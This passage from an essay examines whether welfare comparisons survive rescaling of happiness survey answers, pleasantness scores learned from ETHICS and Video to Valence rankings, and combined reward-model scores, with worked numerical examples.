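| Americans did not become happier as national income rose (the Easterlin paradox) | Reverses at *c* = −0.68, though the reversed result is statistically significant at the 5% level only from −2.25 |
| Happiness is U-shaped over life | The shape changes in many of 12 European countries. Danish men's happiness rises with age at *c* = 4/3 and falls with age at −4/3 |
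| Unemployment lowers national happiness 1.7 times as much as inflation | They count equally at *c* = 0.375, and unemployment appears to raise happiness at 1.075 |
| Some countries are happier than others | Nigeria is first of 59 countries at *c* = 1.72 and last at −1.72 |
| Vouchers for moving to a less poor area made American families happier | Reverses at *c* = 1.33 |
| Married people are happier than people who never married | Reverses at *c* = 0.32 for men and −2.69 for women |
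| Married people living with children are less happy than those without | Reverses at *c* = −0.74 for men and −0.64 for women |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | No longer significant at *c* = −0.35, but reverses only at −4.7 |
| Disabled people are less happy | Reverses at *c* = 1.41 |

To judge how extreme these rescalings are, Bond and Lang compared the resulting happiness distributions with those of American income and wealth. They concluded that rescalings that made happiness no more skewed than wealth could reverse or eliminate nearly all the findings. The exceptions were the findings that disabled people are less happy and that married women are happier than unmarried women.

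Wealth is a weak standard of comparison because there is no particular reason to expect happiness to be distributed like money, and Bond and Lang offer it only as a reference point. The values of *c* in the table also differ greatly in plausibility. To reverse the result for married men, each unit of happiness must count 1.4 times as much as the one below it. To reverse the trend in women's happiness, each unit must count only about 1/110 as much as the one below it, which few people would believe.

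The finding about unemployment and inflation is the closest to a utilitarian verdict, because it weighs one harm against another. Unemployment lowered mean happiness and increased its spread. Bond and Lang suggest that the people it hurts are mostly near the bottom of the scale, while the happiest people tend to have secure jobs. Stretching the bottom of the scale therefore makes unemployment look more harmful, about 2.1 times as harmful as inflation, while stretching the top makes it look less harmful.

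All of this assumes that both groups have the same cut-offs. Researchers cannot test that assumption with only three possible answers, but Bond and Lang rejected it in every case where they could test it using a survey with more answers. In British data, for example, disabled people gave the highest answer once their estimated satisfaction reached 6.7, while other people gave it only once theirs reached 7.7. If these estimates are right, the survey understates how much disability lowers satisfaction. Applying the same rescaling to everyone would not fix this failure of interpersonal comparability.

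### When relabelling the answers cannot reverse a result

Schröder and Yitzhaki showed in 2017 that changing the numbers attached to survey answers could reverse results in simple regressions. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) gives the exact conditions under which this can happen, including in regressions with control variables.

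A group's average equals the lowest label plus, for each step of the scale, the size of the step times the share of people who answered above it. A variable's effect on the average is therefore the sum of its effects on those shares, weighted by step size. If the variable raises every share, its effect is positive whatever the step sizes. If it raises some shares and lowers others, the effect can have either sign, depending on which steps are widened. To test a result, a researcher runs one regression for each cutoff between high and low answers and sees whether the variable's coefficients all have the same sign. For two groups, this amounts to checking sorted dominance among the answers.

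Kaiser and Vendrik illustrate this with the Easterlin paradox. For each unit increase in the logarithm of American income per person, the share of people who said they were not too happy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the share who said they were very happy fell by 5.4. If the three answers (not too happy, pretty happy and very happy) are scored at equal intervals, average happiness falls as income rises. It stops falling if the step from not too happy to pretty happy is 2.11 times as large as the step from pretty happy to very happy. A larger ratio makes the effect of income positive, but no ratio makes it both positive and statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

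Bond and Lang did find significant reversals in the same data. Their method allows happiness to vary within an answer, so two people who both say they are very happy can be far apart, while relabelling the answers gives both the same number. In the example with means of 1 and 0.8, if the cut-offs are 0 and 1, 16% of the first group and 30% of the second would say they were not too happy, while 50% and 45% would say they were very happy. Because the first group has fewer people giving the lowest answer and more giving the highest, no order-preserving relabelling of the three answers can give it the lower average, but exponentiating the underlying scores does.

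The two curves cross at 1.4, inside the range covered by "very happy". The survey has no cut-off above 1, so the reversal depends on what the normal curve implies about how happy the happiest people are. Kaiser and Vendrik consider reversals of this kind highly speculative. But relabelling also assumes that people who give the same answer are about equally happy on average in both groups, which the survey does not observe.

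Kaiser and Vendrik also applied their condition to a large German household survey and found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables. They suggest that when a variable has mixed effects across the scale, the regression may be omitting something, and adding controls may remove the problem. This is good advice for estimating the effect of income, but it is less useful to a utilitarian comparing two policies, because a policy that helps some people and hurts others really does have mixed effects, which no control variable should remove.

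### Tests that use less of the data, or more

Bloem and Oswald proposed a simple robustness test in 2022, in which a researcher splits the answers at the median and repeats the regression using only which half each person is in. An order-preserving rescaling moves nobody between halves, so it cannot change the result. However, the test checks only one of the ten possible splits on a scale from 0 to 10. A finding can pass at the median and still be reversible if the variable has the opposite effect near the top or bottom of the scale.

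Chen and colleagues, also in 2022, instead compared groups by median happiness, which rescaling cannot reorder. In the example with two normal curves, exponentiation changes the medians from 1 and 0.8 to about 2.7 and 2.2, so the first group stays ahead even though its mean falls behind. Like any ranking by medians, this one does not take strength of feeling into account.

Liu and Netzer (2023) used the time people took to answer as additional information. People tend to answer faster when their happiness is far from a cut-off, just as it is quicker to judge whether someone is over six feet when they are very tall than when they are close to six feet. If many people say "very happy" almost immediately, the group probably has many members well above the cut-off. Response times can therefore help estimate the part of the distribution that the three answers don't reveal, which is where the reversal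 in the example came from. The researcher still has to assume something about how speed depends on distance from the cut-off, and to assume that this relationship is similar in the groups being compared.

### From whether a result can flip to how much bending it takes

Asking whether any rescaling reverses a result treats a scale with slightly uneven steps the same as one where a single step covers the whole range. Bond and Lang's *c* measures how extreme a rescaling is, but only for exponential rescalings. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) search all rescalings for the one that reverses a result while departing least from equal steps. They then use experiments to estimate how large a departure is realistic.

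They measure the departure with a cost, *C*:

*C* = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation of the steps)

If a scale has *K* answers and total length *L*, the largest possible standard deviation of the steps is *L*√(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), which occurs when one step covers the whole length and the others shrink to zero. *C* is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 in that extreme case. On a scale from 0 to 10, *K* is 11 and *L* is 10, so *C* is the standard deviation of the ten steps divided by 3.

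Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a scale with *C* = 0.1 as 10% non-linear, because mixing 90% of an evenly spaced scale with 10% of a single jump gives that value. This description can make small values of *C* sound milder than they are. If five of the ten steps have size 1.6 and the other five have size 0.4, *C* is only 0.2, even though the large steps are four times the small ones. At *C* = 0.15, the same pattern makes the large steps about 2.6 times the small ones.

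The cost depends only on the sizes of the steps, not their order, so a smooth curve and a jagged one have the same cost if they contain the same steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur chose this measure because they had no good evidence about which parts of the scale people stretch.

The least costly reversal has a simple formula. Let β be the variable's coefficient with evenly spaced labels, and let *V* be the variance of its coefficients across the different splits into high and low. As long as no step would have to shrink below zero, the minimum cost is

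*C*\* = |β| / (*L*√((*K* − 2)*V*))

A result is therefore harder to reverse when the effect is larger or more uniform across the scale. Reversing the Easterlin example requires a *C* of about 0.36, which makes one step 2.11 times as large as the other.

### How people space their answers

To find out which values of *C* are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,268 people in the UK. They used four methods:

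- They told half the respondents to treat the satisfaction scale as evenly spaced and gave the other half the usual question. If people already spaced their answers evenly, the instruction should have made no difference. Comparing the two distributions gave a *C* of 0.105.
- They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, and later asked for their actual height. The differences in average height between neighbouring ratings gave a *C* of 0.111.
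- The same procedure for weight gave 0.151.
- They asked people to move sliders to show how far apart they considered the answers to be. The average *C* was 0.105, and 42% said their spacing was even.

The methods gave different results for which parts of the scale people stretch, but all showed fairly small departures from equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur called values below 0.15 plausible and values above 0.30 implausible.

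In a June 2026 revision of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) report a larger slider survey in the UK and US. Their preferred estimate is 0.174, and they use 0.20 as a rough upper limit. The design of the sliders may explain some of the increase. In the first survey, leaving the sliders alone recorded an evenly spaced scale. In the second, the sliders started at random positions, which have an average *C* of about 0.3. Kaiser and Lepinteur correct for people who stopped adjusting them too early, but the correction relies on a model of how much effort those people were willing to make.

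These figures are averages of each person's *C*, so they can exaggerate the bend in the scale that a whole group shares. If one person stretches the bottom and another stretches the top, both have a positive *C*, but their average scale may be nearly even. In the revision, differences in spacing were mostly unrelated to characteristics such as age and sex, so much of this bending may cancel out when researchers compare large groups, though it would not in a decision that affects three people.

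Bond and Lang (2014) raise a more basic objection. They accept that people rate their height roughly linearly, but argue that this does not carry over to happiness. Height has agreed units, so we can check the ratings against a tape measure. With happiness, they write, it is as if we could not agree whether to measure height in centimetres, the logarithm of centimetres or the exponential of centimetres. Sliders show how people picture the distances between answers, and the height experiment shows how they use numbers. Treating either as evidence about happiness requires accepting that differences in happiness have sizes that people can report, a view some philosophers have defended on independent grounds.

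### What happened in 73 papers

Kaiser and Lepinteur searched for papers published in 30 leading economics journals between January 2010 and May 2025 that used life satisfaction or a similar measure as an outcome. They found 97 and had the data and code to reproduce 73, which contained 1,610 regressions. These produced 28,522 coefficients, including 3,430 that the original papers discussed and used to support their conclusions.

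| | September 2025 version | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a plausible *C* | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Coefficients that some plausible relabelling reverses | 18%, rounded to about 20% | 25% |
| Coefficients that some relabelling of any kind reverses | About 60% | About 60% |
| Average ratio of the effect of unemployment to that of log income, under plausible relabellings | 0 to −10 | −2 to −5 |

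About 81% of the coefficients counted in the second row belong to control variables that the papers did not print, and many are close to zero. A slightly nonlinear rescaling can reverse the sign of a coefficient near zero, and often nobody had claimed that it was positive or negative. The second row therefore does not show that a fifth or a quarter of published conclusions are unreliable.

The coefficients that papers relied on reversed less often. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Kaiser and Lepinteur separately examined 27 papers mainly about the causes of wellbeing. About a third of the significant results in these papers could be reversed by some relabelling, but 95% of those reversals required a *C* above 0.15 in the first version, and above 0.20 in the revision.

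Borderline results lost statistical significance more easily. Of the coefficients of interest with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 87% lost significance under some relabelling with a *C* below 0.15. Of those with a p-value below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every possible relabelling. Estimates from natural experiments were 9 percentage points less likely to be reversible than estimates for ordinary personal characteristics with equally strong statistical evidence.

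Bond and Lang's claim that nearly every result is reversible is compatible with the finding that about 40% of coefficients cannot be reversed, because the two rest on different kinds of rescaling. Kaiser and Lepinteur change only the numbers assigned to the answers, while Bond and Lang also rescale differences in happiness among people who gave the same answer. To test whether these differences matter, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to place themselves more exactly within the answer they had chosen. Regressions on these finer ratings gave almost the same coefficients as regressions on whole numbers. This suggests that the differences matter little over most of the scale, but the finer ratings also stop at 10, so they cannot show whether some people at the top are far happier than others.

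About 41% of the wellbeing coefficients in five top economics journals could be reversed by some relabelling, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust. Economists who reject happiness scores because the spacing between scores is uncertain would have to be at least as wary of ratings of risk attitudes and trust.

### Why trade-offs are more fragile than signs

Most of these tests check whether something raises or lowers happiness, but a utilitarian choosing between policies usually needs to know how large one effect is relative to another. Even if unemployment lowers wellbeing and income raises it under every relabelling, the ratio between the two effects can change considerably.

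Across nine studies that included both unemployment and income, unemployment lowered wellbeing by about 0.39 standard deviations, and a one-unit increase in log income raised it by about 0.16. On these estimates, a programme that kept one person in work but reduced 30 other people's incomes by about 10% each, or 0.1 units of log income, would do more harm than good, with a total loss of 30 × 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.48 against a gain of 0.39. The programme is worthwhile only if unemployment matters more than three times as much as a unit of log income. The revision's plausible range for that ratio is 2 to 5, so the verdict can reverse without either effect changing sign.

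The first version of the paper gave a range of 0 to 10 and reported that the ratio could vary by an order of magnitude. The revision's narrower range fits better with the separate estimates for unemployment and income, which are the same in both versions. When *C* is below 0.15, the effect of unemployment is between 0.28 and 0.45 and that of income is between 0.11 and 0.17, so the ratio can only be between about 1.6 and 4.1.

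A larger sample would make the estimate for each spacing of the answers more precise, but we still would not know which spacing is right. In the revision's regression on about 1.2 million American survey responses, no relabelling can reverse the effect of unemployment. If the answers are evenly spaced, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If *C* can be as high as 0.20, that amount could be anywhere between $186,000 and $312,000.

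### The same calculation for a sum of welfare scores

The formula for *C*\* also works for utilitarian verdicts if we replace the regression coefficients with the number of people each action places above each step. We can apply it to the earlier scores of 9, 2 and 1 under A and 4, 4 and 3 under B, this time on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Step | People above it under A | People above it under B | Difference |
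|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Each of the five steps from 4 to 9 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here a person counts as above a step if their score is at or beyond its upper end. The ten differences add up to 1, which is A's lead, and their variance is 1.09. The minimum cost of a tie is 1 / (10√(9 × 1.09)), or about 0.032. A slight change in the steps is enough to produce this tie, with the step from 2 to 3 growing to 1.19 and each step between 4 and 9 shrinking to 0.92. Any further change in the same direction puts B ahead.

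The exponential that produces a tie has λ ≈ −0.056 and *C* ≈ 0.053. Searching all relabellings finds a gentler reversal because it can adjust just the steps where the two actions differ. Both values are far below 0.15, so if these were ordinary survey ratings, the evidence on how people space their answers would be much too weak to support the verdict for A.

The limits of 0.15 and 0.20 are not suitable for learned scores, because they come from experiments on how people use a numbered scale, whereas a model's spacing depends on its training data and the formula that turns comparisons into scores. Kaiser and Lepinteur also note in their 2025 appendix that the same smooth curve gets a lower *C* on a scale with more steps. With 101 possible answers, *C* is about 30% of what it is with 11, and for scores with many decimal places it is close to zero however strongly the curve bends. They suggest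 an adjustment that reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, so anyone using *C* on a model's scores should report how finely they divided the scale.

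## Pleasantness models trained on rankings: ETHICS and Video to Valence

Happiness surveys ask people for a number or a graded answer. For pleasantness models, people only say which of two situations is more pleasant, and a neural network then finds numbers that fit their answers. Two public datasets support such models. ETHICS, released in 2020, contains written scenarios, and Video to Valence, released in 2022, contains short videos.

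### Collecting the rankings

For the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, online workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the perspective of a typical person from the US. In one pair, someone eats either a sour apple or a sour laundry capsule. In another, someone learns that they have cancer either on their birthday or at their wedding. Seven other workers re-ranked each set of scenarios, and the researchers kept the set only if a majority agreed with the original order. About 23,000 pairs remained.

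The model reads each scenario separately and outputs one number. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the more pleasant scenario gets the higher number, so guessing gives 50%. The best model in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* correctly ordered 81.9% of ordinary test pairs and 67.4% of a harder set that the researchers built by filtering out easy pairs.

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, applied the same method to 26,670 silent videos of about 14 seconds each. They collected up to nine judgements per pair and kept a pair only if at least eight workers agreed. Their best model ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, but it got the whole order right for only 44.6% of lists of three or four videos. Guessing would get 17% of those lists right.

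The instructions asked which video the worker thought other workers would find more pleasant, so the labels partly record expected consensus. Workers could say whether their preference was strong or slight, but the training labels record only its direction. Other models can use preference strength. The generalised Bradley–Terry model in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), for example, accepts graded comparisons, typically any value from −1 to 1, whereas the classical model accepts only a win or a loss.

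### Later results

Later language models did better at choosing between scenarios. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 chose correctly in 88 of 100 hard pairs. They showed it both scenarios and asked which was preferable, so it produced no scores to add up. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), however, GPT-4 was 1.1 percentage points behind a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, on this task.

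In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried a much simpler scoring method. They took the list of numbers an OpenAI model uses to represent each scenario, found the single direction along which these lists varied most, and scored each scenario by its position along that direction. The scores ordered 73.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large trained on the rankings. They used the labels only to determine which end was pleasant and where to put a cut-off. The spacing between their scores came from how the OpenAI model represents text, whereas the spacing between BERT-large's scores came from the ranking loss. Nearly equal accuracy therefore gives no reason to expect the two sets of scores to produce the same sums.

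The rankings themselves are also open to dispute. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, relabelled 100 of the utilitarianism pairs and disagreed with the original label on 19%. They judged that 17% of the prompts needed more context. They also object that only hedonists, who are one kind of utilitarian, equate welfare with pleasantness.

### What the training loss fixes

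Accuracy depends only on order. If we put all of a model's scores through the same increasing function, its accuracy on every possible test set stays exactly the same. The training loss is more demanding. For a pair whose first scenario has the "more pleasant" label, both datasets' models minimise

loss = ln(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the first score minus the second. This is the Bradley–Terry model, fitted one pair at a time, so stretching or squeezing the scores changes the loss.

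If many workers labelled the same pair and a share *p* of them chose the first scenario, the average loss would be lowest when *d* equalled the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Sun and colleagues note that matching these probabilities may be harder than getting the order right.

Even with a perfect match, the gaps would reflect how widely people agree, which, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, need not track importance. Almost everyone would rather avoid both stubbing a toe and breaking a leg, so the loss favours roughly equal gaps for the two, unless comparisons with other scenarios make them differ.

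In practice the training data do not include *p*. Each pair has one label, so a pair that the ETHICS re-rankers approved by four votes to three gets the same label as one they approved unanimously. When the model orders a pair correctly, a larger gap always lowers the loss, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. A model that already orders every training pair correctly can therefore lower its loss by doubling all its scores. This growth is limited by the end of training, any penalty on large weights, and the pairs the model gets wrong, where a larger gap raises the loss. The gaps therefore depend partly on engineering choices unrelated to welfare.

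RoBERTa-large's published scores show how unreliable the gaps can be. It gave "I won $100,000" a score of 15.2 and "I won $101,101" a score of 11.5. If that gap is read as log-odds, about 98% of people would find the smaller prize more pleasant. A meteor wiping out all life on Earth scored −16.4. The gap between that and the $100,000 prize is 31.6, which corresponds to odds of about 50 trillion to one. A set of 23,000 pairs can't provide evidence of agreement that strong, so the network must have extrapolated.

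### What discarding disputed pairs does to the gaps

Filtering changes the frequencies from which a model could learn spacing. Suppose every worker, including the pair's writer, independently has a 75% chance of preferring the first scenario. An ETHICS pair then survives with the first scenario ranked higher when the writer and at least four of the seven re-rankers choose it, which happens 69.7% of the time. It survives with the opposite label 1.8% of the time. The odds among surviving pairs are therefore about 40 to 1, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.68, compared with 1.10 without filtering.

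| Workers who prefer the first scenario | Gap without filtering | Gap after the ETHICS filter | Gap after the Video to Valence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.30 | 2.92 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.68 | 7.94 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 8.10 | 16.06 |

Multiplying every gap by the same number would be harmless, since that is an affine rescaling. The Video to Valence filter comes close to this, multiplying the three gaps by 7.2 to 7.3. The ETHICS filter is less even, with multipliers from 3.2 to 3.7, so the largest gap in the table grows from 5.4 to 6.2 times the smallest.

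The bigger problem is that a model would need far more data to learn these gaps. After the Video to Valence filter, a pair with 75% agreement gets the minority's label about once in 2,800 cases, and a pair with 90% agreement about once in 9 million. A model trained on only 11,038 comparisons can hardly distinguish the two kinds of pair. The filter also makes close calls scarce, since it keeps 77% of pairs with 90% agreement but only 7% of those with 60% agreement and 4% of those that split people evenly.

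Near-unanimous labels also make the choice of formula more important. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows from a more general one if the difference in quality between two options has a logistic distribution. Without the ETHICS filter, the gap at 90% is 5.4 times the gap at 60% under a logistic distribution and 5.1 times under a normal one. With the filter, the ratios are 6.2 and 4.3, respectively.

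A Japanese version of the dataset, *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), gives some idea how much disagreement filtering can hide. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.18 for the wellbeing pairs and at least 0.59 for every other category. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low figure to the subjectivity of wellbeing, and argue that dropping pairs with significant disagreement protected the dataset's quality. GPT-4o answered 93.4% of a sample of the remaining pairs correctly. Dropping disputed pairs is reasonable when testing whether a model can predict the usual order, but a Bradley–Terry model estimates distances from that very disagreement.

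### The claim that utilities are affine

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* gives two reasons for asking for rankings instead of numerical ratings. Similarly good scenarios would be hard to label on a coarse scale, and utilities are "defined up to a positive affine transformation", for which the paper cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory.

If that were true of the learned scores, the choice of scale would not affect comparisons between sums over equal numbers of people. But von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their result from preferences between gambles, and the ETHICS workers ranked definite scenarios. Such a ranking fixes utilities only up to an increasing function. The logistic loss narrows the possibilities further, but only by assuming a formula that relates agreement among workers to the distance between scores, and the filter has removed most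 of the evidence about agreement.

The dataset also builds in an assumption about how to compare welfare between people. Workers judged for a typical American, so a model trained on their rankings gives a description the same score whoever it is about, even if that person would gain or lose far more than a typical American would.

### Uses that need more than order

Much of the later work depends only on the order. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treats the task as ranking, on the grounds that pleasantness is a ranked quality. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) use the pairs to find parts of a language model that carry information about utilitarian judgements. They measure success with a rank correlation, which stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the predictions.

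*Representation Engineering* (2023) uses ETHICS scenarios to extract a utility score from a language model's internal activity, then puts the score into a formula for risk that averages max(0, −*U*) over the possible outcomes. Only outcomes with negative utility *U* count, so the formula requires spacing and also a zero point, which comparisons do not supply. For example, an action that leads to utilities of 4 or −2 with equal probability has a risk of 1, and an action that leads to −0.5 for certain has a risk of 0.5. Subtracting 2 from every utility preserves every comparison, but the risks become 2 and 2.5, so the second action is now riskier.

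The computed risks had a long tail, so the researchers took their logarithms before plotting them against risk scores read directly from the model. They found a clear linear correlation. This is evidence that the two measures are related, but we can't infer which scale measures risk correctly from the fact that taking logarithms straightens the plot.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, add scores across moral theories instead of across people. They treat the output of an ETHICS-trained model as the value that utilitarianism assigns to an action, divide it by the standard deviation of the scores for the available actions, and add it to scores from models of deontology and virtue ethics. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, so an affine rescaling cannot change the final ranking. With two actions, no increasing rescaling can change it, because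 the gap between two numbers is always the same multiple of their standard deviation. With three or more, the spacing of the scores can affect the ranking, because it determines how close the middle actions are to the best.

Takeshita and colleagues had to estimate a cut-off from 1,000 examples in another part of ETHICS to sort actions into right and wrong with the utilitarian model. They used zero as the cut-off for the other two models.

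### Testing a sum of pleasantness scores

Neither dataset's paper adds scores across people or checks whether such a total survives rescaling. The scores below are therefore invented, but similar in size to RoBERTa-large's.

A pipe bursts in a block of four flats on a Saturday. Under action A, the landlord shuts off everyone's water for the afternoon so that a plumber can fix it. Under action B, the landlord waits until Monday, and the flood ruins one tenant's furniture. Two models score each person's situation:

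| Person | Model 1, action A | Model 1, action B | Model 2, action A | Model 2, action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with the burst pipe | −2.1 | −9.4 | −2.4 | −7.0 |
| Neighbour cooking for friends | −0.8 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| Neighbour washing clothes | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Neighbour reading | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Total | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.3 | 1.7 |

Both models rank the eight situations in the same order, so they have the same accuracy on all 28 pairs, whatever the correct labels are. But the total score is higher for repairing the pipe immediately under the first model, and higher for waiting under the second.

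The training loss would barely distinguish the two models on the comparison that matters most. For the tenant with the burst pipe, the gap between the two actions is 7.3 in the first model and 4.6 in the second. The 2.7 difference is more than four times A's lead in the first model, yet it changes the loss on a correctly labelled pair by less than 0.01. The first model predicts that about 1 person in 1,500 would prefer the flood and the second predicts about 1 in 100, but seven or nine judgements are too few to distinguish these rates.

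For the full test, the first model's sorted scores are −2.1, −0.8, 0.5, 1.9 for A and −9.4, 2.1, 2.6, 3.6 for B. A is higher at the first position and lower at the other three, so some order-preserving rescaling applied to both lists must reverse the verdict. A's total is 0.6 higher, but three of B's scores and none of A's are above 2, so adding more than 0.2 to every score above 2 puts B ahead.

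No concave rescaling can reverse the verdict, because the sum of A's lowest scores is higher than B's whether we add the lowest one, two, three or four (−2.1, −2.9, −2.4 and −0.5 for A, compared with −9.4, −7.3, −4.7 and −1.1 for B). The verdict therefore holds if the model understates how much worse things get at the bottom of the scale, but it can reverse if the model overstates this. Among exponential rescalings, A and B tie at a curvature of about 0.012, where a small gain at −9.4 counts 14% less than the same gain at 3.6. The rankings cannot establish the spacing between scores that precisely.

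Rescaling each person's scores separately can also reverse the verdict, because three people do better under B. Multiplying the flooded tenant's scores by 0.9 is enough, so the tenant would not have to be unusually calm for the result to change.

Some of the first model's verdicts would pass the test. Suppose under action C, the plumber shuts off water only to the flooded flat, and the landlord gives everyone a small rent rebate for the noise. The model gives the tenant −2.3 and the neighbours, in the order of the table, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.8. When the scores for each action are sorted from lowest to highest, each of C's scores is higher than the matching score for B. C therefore beats B under every common rescaling, even though the neighbour cooking for friends is slightly worse off than under B.

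This protects the verdict against errors in the spacing of the scores, but not in their order. Three of the four sorted scores are higher by only 0.2 or 0.3. RoBERTa-large scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, so rewording a description can move a score by several times that margin. Anyone running the test on a real model should therefore repeat it with reworded descriptions.

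## Reward models: summing log-sigmoid scores instead of raw ones

Pleasantness models score situations, while a reward model scores a chatbot's possible responses to a prompt. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a network learns scores that fit their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty helps the chatbot keep what it learned earlier and makes mistakes in the reward model harder to exploit.

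Developers often want a language model to have several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They commonly train a reward model for each property and add up the scores, sometimes with weights. As when welfare is summed across people, a very high score on one property can outweigh a low score on another. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that every increasing transformation of a reward preserves people's preferences between responses, and ask whether some transformations are better than others.

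### Deriving the transformation from a goal

If *u*(*y*) is the score that training uses for response *y*, the training maximises

average of *u* − γ × (drift from the starting model)

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, the chatbot's probability of giving response *y* is proportional to

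(starting model's probability of *y*) × e^(*u*(*y*)/γ)

The spacing of the scores therefore matters even with a single reward model. At γ = 1, each extra point of *u* makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Wang and colleagues want the chatbot to respond as the starting model would if someone threw away all its bad responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *y* among the good responses is proportional to

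(starting model's probability of *y*) × P(good | *y*)

At γ = 1, the two expressions match if *u*(*y*) = ln P(good | *y*). Other values of γ only strengthen or weaken the preference for good responses.

They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(*r* − *r*_ref), where *r* and *r*_ref are the two responses' scores and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) is the sigmoid function. The score to use in training is therefore

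*u* = ln σ(*r* − *r*_ref)

With several properties, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, judgements of different properties are independent. The probability that the response is good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the log-sigmoid scores. Adding raw scores instead multiplies the odds, which does not generally give the probability of any event.

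### An example where the verdict flips

Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has a 0.45 chance on the first property and a 0.99 chance on the second. The first response's odds are 9 and 9, and the second's are 9/11 and 99. Each pair multiplies to 81, so the two responses' raw scores have equal sums. The last row of the table changes the 0.99 to 0.995.

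| Response | Chance of beating the reference on each property | Sum of raw scores | Chance of beating it on both | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 and 0.9 | 4.39 | 0.810 | −0.21 |
| Second | 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.446 | −0.81 |
| Second, slightly improved | 0.45 and 0.995 | 5.09 | 0.448 | −0.80 |

In the tied case, the transformed sums favour the first response by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 1. After the small improvement, the raw sums favour the second response by a factor of 2.0, but the transformed sums still favour the first by a factor of 1.8, so the rescaling reverses the verdict.

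The improved second response has raw scores of −0.20 and 5.29, while the first has 2.20 and 2.20. Because the second response's lowest score is below the first's, some concave rescaling must reverse its lead. In the exponential family, a curvature of about −0.094 is enough. At that curvature, a small gain at 5.29 counts 60% as much as one at −0.20. Under the log-sigmoid, which flattens high scores much more, it counts less than 1% as much.

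The result holds whether or not the two judgements are independent, because the first response has at least a 0.8 chance of being good on both properties and the second has at most a 0.45 chance. In closer cases, the independence assumption can determine which response ranks higher. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.7 for one response and 0.5 and 0.99 for another, the second is just ahead under independence, 0.495 to 0.49. But if the judges who find the first response helpful are also the ones who find it harmless, its chance of being good on both could be as high as 0.7, while the second's cannot exceed 0.5.

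### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, which can differ for each prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare raw sums for two responses to the same prompt, but it can change the verdict after a nonlinear rescaling, as the added constant did with logarithms. Subtracting the reference response's score removes the constant, but the result then depends on which reference we choose.

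In the example with 0.995, suppose we choose a reference that scores 6 points higher on both properties. The first response now has a 2.2% chance of beating it on each property, while the second has chances of 0.2% and 33%. The transformed sums now favour the second response, whose two chances have a product 1.4 times as large, although neither response has changed. The switch happens when the reference is about 5.1 points higher. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the transformed sum ranks the responses as the raw sum does.

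Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but achievable, in a range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. Their default is the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. When there are several properties, the references also act as weights. Lowering the reference for one property makes further gains on it count for less, so training concentrates on the others.

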